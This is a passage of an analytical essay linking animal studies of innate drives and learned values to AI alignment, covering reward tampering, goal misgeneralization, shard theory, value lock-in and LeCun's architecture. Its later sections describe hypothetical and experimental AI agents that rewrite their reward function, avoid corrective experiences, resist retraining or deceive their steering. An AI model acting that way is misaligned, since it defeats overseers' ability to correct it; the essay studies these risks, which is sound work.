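Byrnes suspects that timing explains much of the difference. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came as it withdrew. In the sugar-water experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap. Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily signals, such as a taste, become very weak when the outcome is even a few steps away, while the learned guess about valence extends much further. On this view, the thirsty rat's cortex can predict the drink, and its innate circuits contain the rule that drinking relieves thirst. But when the rat looks at the lever, these circuits don't receive a strong enough prediction of drinking to trigger the rule.

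Balleine's first study contains some evidence for this. Rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but did not open the flap. They still seemed to value pressing the lever even though they no longer seemed to want the food. The smell of food near the flap might explain the difference, so the experimenters examined the effect more carefully in 1995. They found that experiencing the outcome in the new state mattered only slightly for actions with almost immediate results, but more for actions with distant ones.

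Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the watermelon stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. The sickness had given him an aversion to watermelon, but the aversion had not changed his plan to eat it.

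Another salt experiment, by Dickinson and a colleague in 1983, shows that an innate signal can favour an action that has nothing to do with the need. The rats' cage had one door to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door. When the experimenters made the rats short of salt, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever, the two groups pressed it equally often.

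Yet how often the rats pressed the lever depended on whether they were short of salt and how much salt water they had encountered in the cage. Byrnes suggests that simply being in the cage made the rats expect salt, and that their innate circuits then gave a positive valence to whatever they were thinking of doing. Pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do.

### Animals that spoil their own training

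Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows and advertisements using food rewards. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes how some of the trained routines broke down. A raccoon learned to pick up a coin and drop it into a container for food. When it had to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together and dipped them into the container without letting go. Raccoons handle food in much the same way. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but over the following weeks they began to drop the coins on the way and root at them with their snouts.

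All of this delayed the food. The animals had learned the routines and performed them well, so they understood the task. A simple reward-learning agent should drop movements that only postpone its reward, but these animals made them more often with practice. The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*.

David and Harriet Williams studied the problem in a controlled experiment with pigeons in 1969. When a key on the wall regularly lights up before grain arrives, pigeons start to peck the key, although they don't need to. Williams and Williams made each peck cancel the grain. A pigeon could get all of its food by not pecking, but the birds kept pecking and lost much of it.

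Dayan and Berridge describe reactions like this as *Pavlovian*, after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at signals of food. A cue triggers such a reaction because it predicts something good or bad, regardless of whether the reaction helps to obtain or avoid it. They explain that evolution might build an animal this way because the number of possible actions is enormous, and pecking at things that predict grain usually works for a pigeon. An innate tendency to peck saves the bird from discovering this for itself, but makes it inflexible when pecking is the wrong response.

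The reactions depend on which reward the animal expects. Pigeons peck a key differently when it predicts water than when it predicts food. But the animal doesn't mistake the cue for the reward. In another experiment, the arrival of a second rat signaled food to a hungry rat, which approached and groomed the newcomer but did not try to eat it.

Behaviour alone can't establish that the pigeon's peck bypasses its evaluation of plans altogether. Byrnes's explanation of the 1983 salt experiment could also apply to the pigeon. The expectation of grain might produce a positive valence while the bird is attending to the key, and that valence would extend to the thought of pecking. Byrnes discusses a similar case in which rats got food only if they took long enough to run down a corridor. They ran too fast about half the time or more. He regards this as voluntary behaviour by an excited animal imagining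 the food at the end.

Either explanation is a problem for the idea that inner conflict is always a contest between drives. The pigeon's only relevant drive is hunger, and pecking works against it, so Byrnes's comparison of the hunger striker with someone who is both hungry and sleepy doesn't apply. The conflict is between an innate way of getting food and what the bird could learn about getting it in this box. That sounds more like Hawkins's old brain resisting the new one, except that here both serve the same goal.

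### Winning money by doing nothing

People make a related mistake. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) asked 47 adults to learn how to respond to four abstract pictures. After each picture, a circle appeared on one side of a screen, and the person could press the button for that side or do nothing. Two of the pictures offered a chance to win £1, and the other two carried a risk of losing £1. In each pair, the correct response was to press for one picture and do nothing for the other. Nobody told the participants which response was correct. A correct response led to the better result 80% of the time, and an incorrect one 20% of the time.

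Participants were better at learning to press for a win than to avoid a loss, and better at learning to hold still to avoid a loss than to win. Only 26 of the 47 met the researchers' standard for learning all four responses, which included getting at least 80% right for every picture in the second half of the task.

*Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act* reports accuracy in a later version of the task, averaged over all participants. They were right 88% of the time when they had to press to win, but only 58% when they had to hold still to win. When the aim was to avoid a loss, accuracy was 77% for pressing and 78% for holding still.

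Guitart-Masip and colleagues explained the pattern with a model that compares two weights:

weight of acting = Q(go) + b + p × V

weight of not acting = Q(no-go)

Q(go) and Q(no-go) are learned estimates of the value of each response to a particular picture. The constant b is a general bias towards acting, which the researchers included because people pressed too often from the start. V is the learned value of the picture itself, whatever the person does. It is positive if the picture usually leads to a win and negative if it usually leads to a loss. The number p, which is never negative, determines how strongly V affects the tendency to act.

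Suppose someone has learned that holding still is the better response to one of the winning pictures, so that Q(go) is 0.2 and Q(no-go) is 0.8. V is also 0.8, and there is no general bias. At p = 0.5, acting has a weight of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is less than the 0.8 for holding still, so the person doesn't press. At p = 1, acting has a weight of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, so the person presses. The two weights are equal at p = 0.75. The person's estimates of both responses are correct and don't change with p.

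The model includes some randomness, so the larger weight makes a response more likely but not certain. With these numbers and no additional noise, the chance of pressing would be 45% at p = 0.5 and 55% at p = 1. Without influence from V, it would be 35%.

The model also explains why practice helps less than expected. As people get better at holding still, they win more often, which raises V and adds to the weight of pressing. For a picture that threatens a loss, V is negative, so p × V makes pressing less likely even when pressing would avoid the loss.

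This model explained the data better than simpler ones, even after the researchers penalised it for its extra complexity, and it predicted the choices of 43 of the 47 people better than chance. A model in which people differed only in how much they cared about wins and losses explained the results less well.

V is learned in this model, like the Q values, but the link from V to action may be innate. This link makes people more likely to act when they expect something good. Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011), in *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, describe such responses as hard-wired and say they can help or harm learned behaviour. The button presses alone can't confirm that the responses are hard-wired. Adults have learned over many years that they usually have to act to get a reward, and a habit formed this way could produce presses that fit the same formula.

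The brain scans are inconclusive, because Guitart-Masip and colleagues found no region whose activity reflected V in a way that could explain the bias. They did find that part of the frontal cortex was more active in successful learners when they prepared to hold still, which fits the idea that they had to suppress a tendency to press. The strength of the interference depends on the task. *Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference in feedback-based go and nogo learning* used happy and angry faces instead of abstract pictures and found weaker interference.

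### The same mechanisms in an artificial agent

An engineer could imitate the salt-deprived rats by making an agent's reward depend on its internal state. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* apply models of this kind to salt appetite. In simplified form, the agent has a target level of salt, and a drink's reward is how much closer it brings the agent to that target. Suppose the target is 100 units and a drink adds 5. If the agent is at 90 units, the drink reduces its distance from the target from 10 to 5, so the reward is +5. If the agent is already at 100, the same drink moves it 5 units away from the target, so the reward is −5.

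But state-dependent reward isn't enough to reproduce the rats' first approach to the lever. A robot that has visited its charging station only with a full battery, and that stores a single value for the station, has learned that going there wastes time. It will drive past the station the first time its battery runs low. To turn towards the station at once, it needs to predict that the station will charge it, and something has to evaluate that prediction according to the battery's current level. In Byrnes's picture, the reward function does this, so its inputs have to include the agent's predictions as well as the battery level.

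A reward that responds to predictions can also produce useless behavior. The rats in the salt experiment chewed a metal lever, although it contained no salt and pressing it had never produced any. A robot with the same design might be drawn to anything it associated with charging.

An engineer could instead give a robot a fixed reflex that bypasses its planner, such as backing away whenever a sensor detects an edge. The reflex would work on the robot's first day, before it had learned anything. But a reflex that drove the robot towards any light that predicted charging would cause the pigeon's problem in a building where approaching the light switched the charger off. Predicting charging more accurately would only trigger the reflex more reliably. The formula for the button presses describes something in between, because it adds an automatic push towards one option, but a strong enough learned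 preference can still override it.

Changing an agent's reward can change which plans it makes, but adding a reflex changes only what the agent does when something triggers that reflex. Byrnes objects that a capable planner could find a way around simple safety programs, and the same objection applies to reflexes.

### From seconds to years

The salt experiment tested a reaction to a lever in front of the rat, and the people in the button task had one second to respond for £1. A hunger striker, by contrast, keeps to his plan for weeks. If Byrnes is right that predictions of bodily signals weaken rapidly with distance, innate overrides should affect a hunger striker most when bread is within reach and much less when he is planning the next month of his fast. Dickinson's trip to the watermelon stall fits this expectation, but it is only one anecdote.

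Salt is also an unusually favourable case for an innate rule, because it has a distinctive taste and every mammal needs it. The rats are good evidence that the body's needs can reverse a learned value, and Byrnes's explanation of how this happens is plausible. But it doesn't follow that every learned value began with an innate drive, as his argument about the prisoner requires.

Unlike rats, people can also change their minds because of advice. If a doctor tells a patient that he is short of salt, the patient can buy some before he feels any craving. Experiments on rats therefore can't show whether advice works by engaging another drive, as Byrnes would say, or by giving the patient a reason, as Nagel would.

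## Refusing an experience that would change one's wants: learned goals against the reward signal

Tasting a delicious new food can give a person a new goal. In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (2020), Byrnes describes someone who does this and is soon planning trips to a different shop to buy more. People usually enjoy this sort of change. But in a discussion of the same idea, Byrnes said he would be reluctant to read nihilist philosophers if he expected them to make him stop caring about the future.

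Nothing in the salt experiment suggests that the rats foresaw the change in their own tastes. Someone who avoids a book because it would change what he wants has to predict how reading it would affect his later choices, and then judge those choices by his current goals.

Byrnes isn't sure why people accept some changes to their wants and resist others. He wouldn't mind losing his taste for chocolate, but if making the world a better place stopped feeling worthwhile, he would want to alter his brain to restore the feeling. He suggests that people protect their goals for the outside world, or perhaps the goals that others praise. A reader replied that somebody who wants more people to have lasting relationships would still want to be able to revise that goal in light of new evidence.

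Ordinary planning may explain part of the difference. Acquiring a taste for a new food barely interferes with a person's other goals, whereas losing all concern for the future would prevent them from achieving most of those goals.

### Steered optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Byrnes uses "optimizer" to mean an algorithm that, at least sometimes, plans ahead to pursue a goal. In a steered optimizer, engineers write the planning algorithm themselves. It learns about the world while it runs, and a separate system monitors it and sends it signals. In the simplest case, the signals are rewards, and the planner forms goals from whatever seems to bring them. Engineers might also steer it by editing its goals or giving it spoken commands.

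Byrnes was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about planners that people find through an automated search instead of writing themselves. The search looks for an algorithm that scores well on some measure. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, can be such a search. If the algorithm it finds is itself a planner with a goal, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer*. The table follows Byrnes's comparison.

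| | Mesa-optimizer | Steered optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the planner | An automated search finds it | Engineers write it |
| Influence from outside | The search scores a whole run, then modifies the algorithm | Another system sends signals during the run |
| Number of training runs | Perhaps millions | As few as one |
| What engineers know about its goals | It may have none, and they can't easily tell what any goals are | It forms goals from the signals, but they can't easily tell which goals it has at a given time |

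The human brain fits both descriptions. Evolution searched over designs for the whole brain, and within each lifetime the steering subsystem sends signals to the learning subsystem.

Byrnes thinks future AGIs are at least as likely to be steered optimizers as mesa-optimizers. One of his reasons is that a system needs a very long run to learn about the whole world, so a search that changes the algorithm only after each run would be extremely slow. He also expects engineers to be able to write a planner sooner than a search could find one, though he says he could be wrong. In 2020 he couldn't name an existing steered optimizer.

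### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

An agent can fail to pursue its designer's aim in two ways. The reward function may not match the aim, which researchers call a failure of *outer alignment*. Or the reward function may be correct but the agent learns a different goal, which is a failure of *inner alignment*.

An agent's score helps to distinguish a badly written reward function from a wrongly learned goal. An agent that exploits a badly written reward function gets a high score for behaviour the designer dislikes, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal gets a low score once its circumstances change, because the reward function still rewards the right behaviour.

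Byrnes illustrates a failure of inner alignment with an all-powerful alien who wants people to take a certain drug. The alien builds their brains to recognise the drug's chemical signature and then install a desire for more. Anyone who tries the drug will want it again, but people who understand the mechanism may refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. This can happen even though the reward function would reward the drug as the alien intended if anyone took it.

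### Choosing between the goal and the signal

Suppose a cleaning robot has learned to value tidy rooms. It can keep cleaning or alter the circuit that computes its reward.

| Plan | Tidy rooms | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 10 | 10 |
| Alter the reward circuit | 1 | 100 |

The robot keeps working if its value function scores plans by the number of tidy rooms, because working leads to 10 tidy rooms and altering the circuit leads to 1. If its value function scores plans by the reward signal, the robot alters the circuit, because that leads to a reward of 100 instead of 10. The robot's world model and predictions can be the same in both cases, even though it learned to value different things.

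A robot could also value both. If it adds the number of tidy rooms to *w* times the signal, the two plans score:

keep working = 10 + 10*w*

alter the circuit = 1 + 100*w*

The scores are equal when *w* = 0.1. With any larger weight on the signal, the robot alters its circuit, even though tidy rooms also count toward the scores.

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a human example of a planner that values its goal. He thinks the moon is wonderful, and a supervillain threatens to blow it up. He could stop worrying by making himself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling. But he would reject that plan because he judges it by what he values now, and it would not save the moon. A reader replied that people often fail to reason this way.

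The robot that values tidy rooms can still learn to alter its reward circuit. If it alters the circuit once by accident, it receives the signal of 100. With a learning rate of 0.5, its critic then raises the value of altering the circuit from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × (100 − 1) = 50.5. That is more than 10, so next time the robot will alter the circuit on purpose.

If the robot can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid even one trial. It predicts a future in which it keeps altering the circuit and the rooms stay untidy, and its present value function gives that future a low score. People reason the same way when they refuse an addictive drug. Byrnes calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses the term "exploration hacking" for something similar.

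### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when an agent has an *instrumental goal* of interfering with its reward, meaning that interference would help it achieve something else. The paper distinguishes changing the reward function from changing the information that the reward function receives. The cleaning robot could do the first by rewriting the rule so that it gets 100 for doing nothing, or the second by covering its camera with a picture of a tidy room. Everitt and colleagues describe design principles that can prevent both kinds of tampering from becoming instrumental goals.

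The cleaning robot example suggests one way to do this, which is to have the agent judge a change to its reward by its present goal. But this can also make the agent resist repair, like the coffee robot that switches off its microphone. If the engineers wanted to retrain the cleaning robot to be quiet, and this left only one room tidy, the robot would score the plan 1, the same as tampering.

Experiments on tampering mostly involve simpler agents. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small simulated world to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had needs for new views, picking things up and opening doors, and they earned reward whenever these needs fell, as in the models of salt appetite. Metoyer then added an action that set all three needs to zero.

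The action earns surprisingly little, at most 0.75 in total, however often the agent uses it. Each of the three needs starts at 0.5, and the agent's total drive is the sum of their squares, or 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Resetting the needs at the start therefore earns 0.75. As the needs grow again, the agent loses reward, and another reset only returns what it has lost. Solving the task can add up to 1. In the layouts that Metoyer checked, the best plan he found was to reset the needs once or twice and also solve the task.

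The agents didn't learn this plan. They learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, they succeeded in every run. Without the penalty, their behaviour stayed close to random, so they hadn't weighed the task against the signal and chosen the signal. They had no planner to do so. The experiment illustrates how an easy source of reward can prevent learning, but it doesn't test the argument about foresight. The paper is also a single-author preprint based on two small games.

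There is little evidence that language models tamper with their reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) notes that researchers have written much about *wireheading*, in which an agent manipulates the measurement of its own reward, but have seldom demonstrated it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models were trained on tasks that became increasingly easy to cheat at. Some then rewrote their own reward function in fewer than 1% of new test cases, without having been trained to do so. Later training against such behaviour didn't eliminate it. The review calls the evidence weak, partly because the sequence of tasks was artificial.

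### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers have better evidence that learned goals can differ from a correct reward. In the classic demonstration, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a simple video game called CoinRun. The agents had to run from the left side of a level, past enemies and obstacles, to a coin. Their only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the far right, next to a wall.

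The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, a term Rohin Shah proposed. The agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so its success rate can overstate how well it seeks the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned not to get stuck or killed.

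Langosco and colleagues found that the agents did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere when the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level.

The agent had an actor-critic design, and the researchers also measured the critic's value estimates on 950 images, some with a coin and some without. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. If the actor had followed the critic, the agent would have stopped there or gone back, but it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

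So the critic had learned to value the wall, and the actor had learned to go right. Both goals had worked perfectly in training. A planner that consulted its critic before each move would have stopped at the wall, so the experiment doesn't translate directly to Byrnes's model of the brain. The CoinRun agents also could not anticipate being retrained, and when the researchers placed the coin randomly in some training levels, the agents learned to pursue it. The experiment is evidence that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal, but not that an agent will defend that goal against retraining.

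### Newer experiments

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked how rare the informative cases can be. In one of their games, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze, so the mouse may learn to go to the cheese or to the corner.

Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1 maze out of 1,000, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses only about 0.001 per maze on average, so ordinary training does little to correct its mistake. The researchers therefore also measured *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the score the mouse gets. This mouse's regret is 0 in an ordinary maze and 1 in an unusual one. A second program looks for mazes with high regret and makes the mouse practise on them.

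With ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted until about 10% of the levels were informative in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. In the cheese game, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at even lower percentages. But in a game with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged the best possible score.

This approach prevents the agent from choosing its own experiences, so it could help against a planner that avoids correction. But the program must find or create the informative situations, and the reward must be correct in them. For an AGI, the informative situation might be one in which it could seize control of the laboratory, and engineers could hardly let it practise that for real.

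In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's earlier training affects its later goals. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. Some agents trained on one goal, such as a red cross, and others trained on two goals in sequence. Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects, including some with new shapes or colours, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

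Each agent's choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score for each object, based on some of the agent's choices, correctly predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when they no longer earned any reward. Training on a red cross and then a black cross strengthened the preference for crosses but limited the preference for black. Reversing the order of two goals could significantly change what the agent pursued.

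Learning left these agents' old preferences in place when nothing in the new task required removing them. The agents didn't protect their early goals on purpose. So engineers who retrain an AI can fail to remove a bad goal even if the AI doesn't resist.

Language models can also behave well in training and badly elsewhere. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model that responded to questions in one of two ways, depending on the label in front of them. They rewarded correct answers to questions with one label. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions with the other label fell from 40% to zero because the model refused to answer. The researchers built in the behaviour that caused this failure on purpose, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not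 how common it is.

### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope published their theory of human values, *shard theory*, online in 2022. They assume, as Byrnes does, that most of the cortex learns from scratch and that the brain learns partly from reward. But in their theory a learner doesn't automatically want reward. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it.

In Turner and Pope's example, a baby gets some juice, and the taste triggers a reward that makes the baby more likely to reach for juice when it is in sight. As the child's world model improves, this tendency can develop into a plan to get juice from another room. Turner and Pope call such a learned influence on decisions a *shard*. A shard is most active in situations like the ones in which it formed. An adult's choices come from many shards that compete or cooperate.

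The cleaning robot fits this theory, because reward trained it to value tidy rooms rather than reward itself. Turner sees this as a reason for hope, because an AI that acquired good values early in training might later understand itself well enough to protect them from bad updates.

The CoinRun and maze agents also fit, since they pursued things that had come before reward. But none of them could think about the reward signal itself, so the experiments can't establish whether a capable planner that understood its reward circuit would come to value the signal.

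Byrnes's later work suggests one reply to Turner and Pope. Even if an agent's desires don't match the reward at first, the learning rule keeps adjusting them to match it better. In the robot's case, one accidental experience raised the value of altering the circuit from 1 to 50.5. An agent will keep its early values only if it avoids such experiences or something limits what it learns from them.

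Another reply concerns values that are active only in particular situations. A reader of Byrnes's work gave the example of someone whose quickest way to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. He dislikes the smell but doesn't mind wearing a mask so he won't notice it. This reader expects a powerful planner to treat many of its situational values the same way, as obstacles to get around in pursuit of its larger goals.

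A defender of shard theory could answer that many values are about the world rather than the agent's own sensations. A parent who cares about a child, for example, would refuse a drug that removed the worry but left the child in danger. The dispute is partly about which kind of value training would produce in an AGI, and nobody has run an experiment that could settle it.

### Value lock-in

Readers of Byrnes's early work saw a problem with steered optimizers. If the learning part became much more capable than the part that steers it, it might deceive or bypass the steering, either to get more reward or to prevent further changes to its goals. Byrnes agreed, and unless engineers take great care, he expects *value lock-in*, in which the learner becomes clever enough to undermine its steering and keeps whatever goals it has at that time.

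This danger remains under his later view that the two subsystems aren't two agents. A plan to disable the innate circuits would still need a positive valence from them, but they can produce one by using a learned guess.

Byrnes suggested two safeguards, though he wasn't confident in either. Less powerful AIs could steer the learner, running as many fast copies and using tools to inspect its thoughts. Engineers could also try from the start to motivate the learner to accept correction. But the learner might reinterpret that goal as its understanding of the world changed, perhaps long after the engineers had stopped worrying about it.

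One reader thought that a badly aligned steered optimizer might try to escape its steering too early and fail, which would at least warn its makers. Byrnes replied that the optimizer might not understand how its steering works until it could already evade it skilfully.

The argument for lock-in is strongest when an agent cares about the distant future. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes a man partway through a years-long project to prevent nuclear war. He turns down a psychedelic drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, because that contentment would end the project.

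Byrnes calls this sort of resistance a strong default but not inevitable. Many people are glad that their desires have changed over the decades, and think they have become wiser. He admits that they may be rationalising changes they couldn't have prevented. A reader questioned whether the human example would apply to a much more intelligent AGI, because people may accept changes in their goals when they don't plan hard enough to think of preventing them.

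### Correcting desires too little or too much

In a 2025 analysis, Byrnes explains why a learner that keeps accepting corrections could also go wrong. He separates learning about the world from learning what to want. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes your world model but not your desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it changes your desires too. An AGI must keep learning about the world to be useful, but engineers could perhaps limit changes to its desires.

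If they don't, its desires will fit the reward function more and more closely, including any mistakes in it. Byrnes calls this *over-sculpting*. For example, an AGI that gets reward for human approval might force people to approve by kidnapping their families. Wireheading is another possible result.

If the engineers stop the changes too soon, the AGI keeps a goal that further reward would have corrected, a problem called *under-sculpting*. Its final desires may then depend on the order of its experiences, or even on the random numbers used in training. In a small example of this, the goals of Brown and Young's agents depended on which task came first. Byrnes regards this as the lesser problem, since engineers might still be able to make some guesses about the outcome.

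Byrnes worries more about what happens to a goal when the ideas behind it change. Suppose an AGI wants to be helpful, and it meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Persuading him to abandon his faith might be helpful in some ways and not in others. A person would keep consulting their own social instincts until they formed an opinion. Byrnes doubts that an AGI without such instincts would settle the question as a person would, and he expects new technology to create much stranger cases. A reader objected that language models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral questions, using what they have learned from human culture. Byrnes agreed that today's models are basically fine here, but he thinks this is because they imitate human writing, which he doesn't expect future AGIs to depend on.

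If an AGI learned the right desire first and the mistakes later, engineers could stop at the right time. Byrnes doubts that this will usually happen. He compares "don't mislead people" with "don't get caught misleading people". An AGI can learn the second more easily, since people show annoyance when they notice that someone has misled them. It might have the wrong desire from the beginning, leaving no right time to stop.

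Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution. He thinks limits on changes to desires would have to allow some changes and prevent others. One reader liked the analysis but disliked the names for the two problems, because they suggest a safe middle. An AGI could have both problems at once, with some desires that exploit the reward function and others that needed more correction.

### Whose goals should win

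People tend to admire someone who refuses an addictive drug. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because they are addictive, and few would call that a malfunction. But in the story of the alien, the same kind of refusal defeats the designer's plan.

A reader of Byrnes's early work noticed that we want to stop rewards from corrupting our own goals, but we want an AGI's goals to match the reward we have given it. Byrnes only partly agreed about people, because he enjoys discovering a new food and doesn't mind that it changes what he wants.

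We judge a change in our desires by the desires we already have, so we naturally side with the learner in our own case. The designer of an AGI is in the alien's position. Whether the designer should want the AGI to resist changes depends on the AGI's goals at the time. Resistance would protect good goals from a faulty reward function, as Turner hopes, but it would also protect bad goals from engineers trying to correct them. The man with the disarmament project seems right to refuse the drug because we share his aim. An AGI equally devoted to a harmful project would have the same reason to refuse retraining.

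## LeCun's architecture: fixed drives joined to a learned world model

To keep an AI's goals from drifting, an engineer could fix its basic drives before it starts to learn and never let training change them. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an AI designed this way. LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wrote the paper while he was a researcher at Meta. He calls it a position paper and says that almost all of its ideas are old, so its main contribution is how it combines them. His design is probably the most explicit one in AI with a division like the one Byrnes sees in the brain.

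### The parts and what they compute

LeCun's agent tries to minimize a number he calls *energy*, which measures its discomfort. Energy is reward with the sign reversed, so pain raises it and pleasure lowers it. The agent has seven parts, counting the two halves of its cost module separately.

| Part | What it does | Nearest counterpart in the brain, according to LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world | Sensory areas of the cortex |
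| World model | Predicts future states, including the results of actions | Parts of the prefrontal cortex |
| Intrinsic cost | Computes immediate discomfort by fixed rules | Reward structures in the basal ganglia, and the amygdala |
| Critic | Learns to predict future intrinsic cost | Part of the prefrontal cortex |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Hippocampus |
| Actor | Proposes and carries out actions | Premotor cortex |
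| Configurator | Sets up the other parts for the task at hand | Parts of the prefrontal cortex |

LeCun says his comparisons with the brain are speculative. They differ from Byrnes's because Byrnes counts the amygdala and striatum among the parts that learn. LeCun's design could work whichever of them is right about the anatomy.

The *intrinsic cost* serves as the steering subsystem. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for overheating, low battery and too much force on its body. He also suggests curiosity, enjoyment of human company and praise, and discomfort when people are in pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a term for violating hard-coded rules of behaviour. Neither training nor outsiders may change these terms, because LeCun wants to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

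The total cost of a state *s* is the weighted sum of the fixed terms and the critic's learned terms:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

Each IC is a fixed drive, and each TC is a learned prediction. The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v*, so the agent can focus on different things at different times.

The critic learns from memory. Suppose the robot once had 30% of its charge left, and an hour later its battery was nearly flat and the intrinsic cost was 9. The critic retrieves the earlier state, predicts the later cost and adjusts itself to bring its prediction closer to 9. In more elaborate versions, it predicts a sum of future costs. LeCun thinks hunger and pain may come from something like the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation from something like the critic. He concludes that machines of this kind will inevitably have the equivalent of emotions.

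In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions produce it. LeCun's agent contains its own cost function, so it can calculate how a small change to a plan would change the cost without trying it in the world. For this reason, he considers his proposal closer to optimal control, the branch of engineering concerned with finding the best way to steer a known system. Byrnes still classifies it as model-based reinforcement learning.

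### A robot low on charge

The agent plans in a cycle:

1. Perception estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module computes the cost of each state and adds up the results.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until it finds a good plan.
6. The actor carries out only the first action or the first few, and then the whole cycle starts again.

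Suppose an office robot's battery is low and a person is standing in the corridor to the charger. The robot's intrinsic cost has two terms, each between 0 and 10. One rises as the battery runs down, and the other rises as the robot gets closer to a person. The table gives invented values for three future steps, with the battery term's weight fixed at 1.

| Plan | Battery cost at each step | Nearness cost at each step | Total, nearness weight 1 | Total, nearness weight 2 |
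|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Take a detour | 8, 9, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Squeeze past the person | 8, 4, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 18 | 24 |

The actor might first consider waiting, which has a cost of 24, then the detour, at 22, and finally choose squeezing past, at 18. If the nearness weight is 2, squeezing past has a cost of 12 + 2 × 6 = 24, so the robot takes the detour. Squeezing past and the detour have equal costs at a weight of about 1.67.

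The critic lets the robot get the same answer while predicting fewer steps. Without the critic, if the robot looked only one step ahead, squeezing past would seem the worst plan, at 8 + 6 = 14 against 8 for each of the others. A critic that had learned to predict the sum of the later costs would add 4 for squeezing past, 14 for the detour and 16 for waiting. The totals would again be 18, 22 and 24.

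If this robot has an inner conflict, it is the kind Byrnes describes, in which rival drives contribute to one total, because the fixed part doesn't propose plans of its own and the learned part has no separate goals. But in LeCun's design the configurator, a learned part of the agent, can change how much each drive counts, whereas in Byrnes's model of the hunger striker innate circuits set how much hunger counts.

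LeCun also allows the agent to act without planning. It has only one world model, which can work on only one task at a time, so he proposes that the actor learn to imitate the plans the cycle produces. The agent can then respond to a familiar situation immediately, much as a practised driver does, without first consulting the world model or the cost.

### Safe by construction

LeCun calls this approach *objective-driven AI* and believes it would make machines safe. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, said in an interview that people would need to build something like maternal instincts into AI. In a response quoted by Crest Africa, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea, which is to design machines so that they can act only to achieve the goals people set for them and only within guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as essential safeguards.

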